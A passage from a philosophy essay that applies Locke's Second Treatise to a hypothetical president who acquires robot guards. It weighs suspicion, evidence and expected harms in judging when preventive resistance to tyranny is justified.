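His last-resort condition removes much of the conflict in year 1. While courts and elections still work, the people may not use force, so they don't yet need the evidence that would justify it. A voter can oppose the robot guard on a 20 per cent suspicion, or on no suspicion at all, because she thinks no president should have one. If she is wrong about him, nobody has died and the country can buy the robots later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even where people can't change the government through the law, protests, general strikes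 and civil disobedience may make a revolution unnecessary.

Early political action can also improve the evidence. Suppose that parliament asks to inspect the robots' software, and that an honest president would refuse one time in four, perhaps to protect military secrets, while a would-be tyrant would refuse nine times in ten. If the president refuses, the chance that he is planning a tyranny rises from 20 to about 47 per cent. If he agrees, it falls to about 3 per cent. A tyrant might agree and show the inspectors the wrong software, so the test only works if they can check the machines actually in use.

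Year 5 remains a hard case because the president has packed some courts, but others still rule against him. Locke excused the traveller from going to court when a highwayman held a sword to his chest, because there was no time. By the same reasoning, a lawsuit is no remedy if it will end only after the president can no longer be removed. But any impatient faction can say that the courts are too slow, so it should at least have to show which lawful step it tried, how the president blocked it, and why the next one would come too late.

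### Whether the right to prevent licenses revolt on suspicion

Critics of section 220 can object that almost any government might become a tyranny, so a right to prevent tyranny is a right to attack almost any government. Locke considered a version of this objection in section 203, where he imagined someone complaining that no government is safe if people may resist whenever they "but imagine" a wrong. He replied that people may use force only against unjust and unlawful force. That is a good reply when the unlawful force is already visible, but a right to prevent tyranny has to apply before then.

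In section 230 Locke asked for "manifest evidence" of the rulers' designs, but in the same sentence he excused people who had "strong suspicions" from the general course of events. He blamed rulers for letting themselves come under suspicion, which is unfair to a president who bought robots because a hostile neighbour had them.

The fear of permanent tyranny makes the objection stronger. Suppose a civil war would do 20 units of harm to a country and an ordinary tyranny would do 100. A revolt in year 1 has a 12 per cent chance of stopping a real tyranny, so it would prevent 12 units of harm on average, less than the war would cause. But if the tyranny would be permanent and do 10,000 units of harm, even a 1 per cent suspicion of it would justify war, because a revolt with a 60 per cent chance of success would prevent 60 units on average. This reasoning could justify attacking nearly every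 government that has a strong army, and governments that expect such attacks would have a reason to strike first.

Locke's theory blocks this reasoning because it does not let people decide by weighing harms alone. A ruler loses his authority by breaking the trust placed in him, and an innocent ruler has not broken it, however terrible it would be if he did. People who attack him by mistake have no right to do so. Locke warned in section 230 that whoever uses force to overturn a just government, "either ruler or subject", must answer for all the bloodshed that follows. A grave danger is a reason to investigate and vote early, but people still need evidence of a breach.

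This leaves the people in danger from a ruler who hides his intentions well. Locke's discussion of Barclay suggests that the people may not always have to discover those intentions. Barclay thought that a king who put his kingdom under a foreign power ceased to be king, even though it might not be "his intention to prejudice the people". Locke added in section 239 that the injury lay in the loss of liberty, whoever the new masters were. On this reasoning, a president would break his trust by giving himself a force that no court, parliament or electorate could stop, even if he meant to use it only against foreign enemies. To judge whether he had done so, the people would have to establish who else could switch the robots off, and they could start asking that in year 1.
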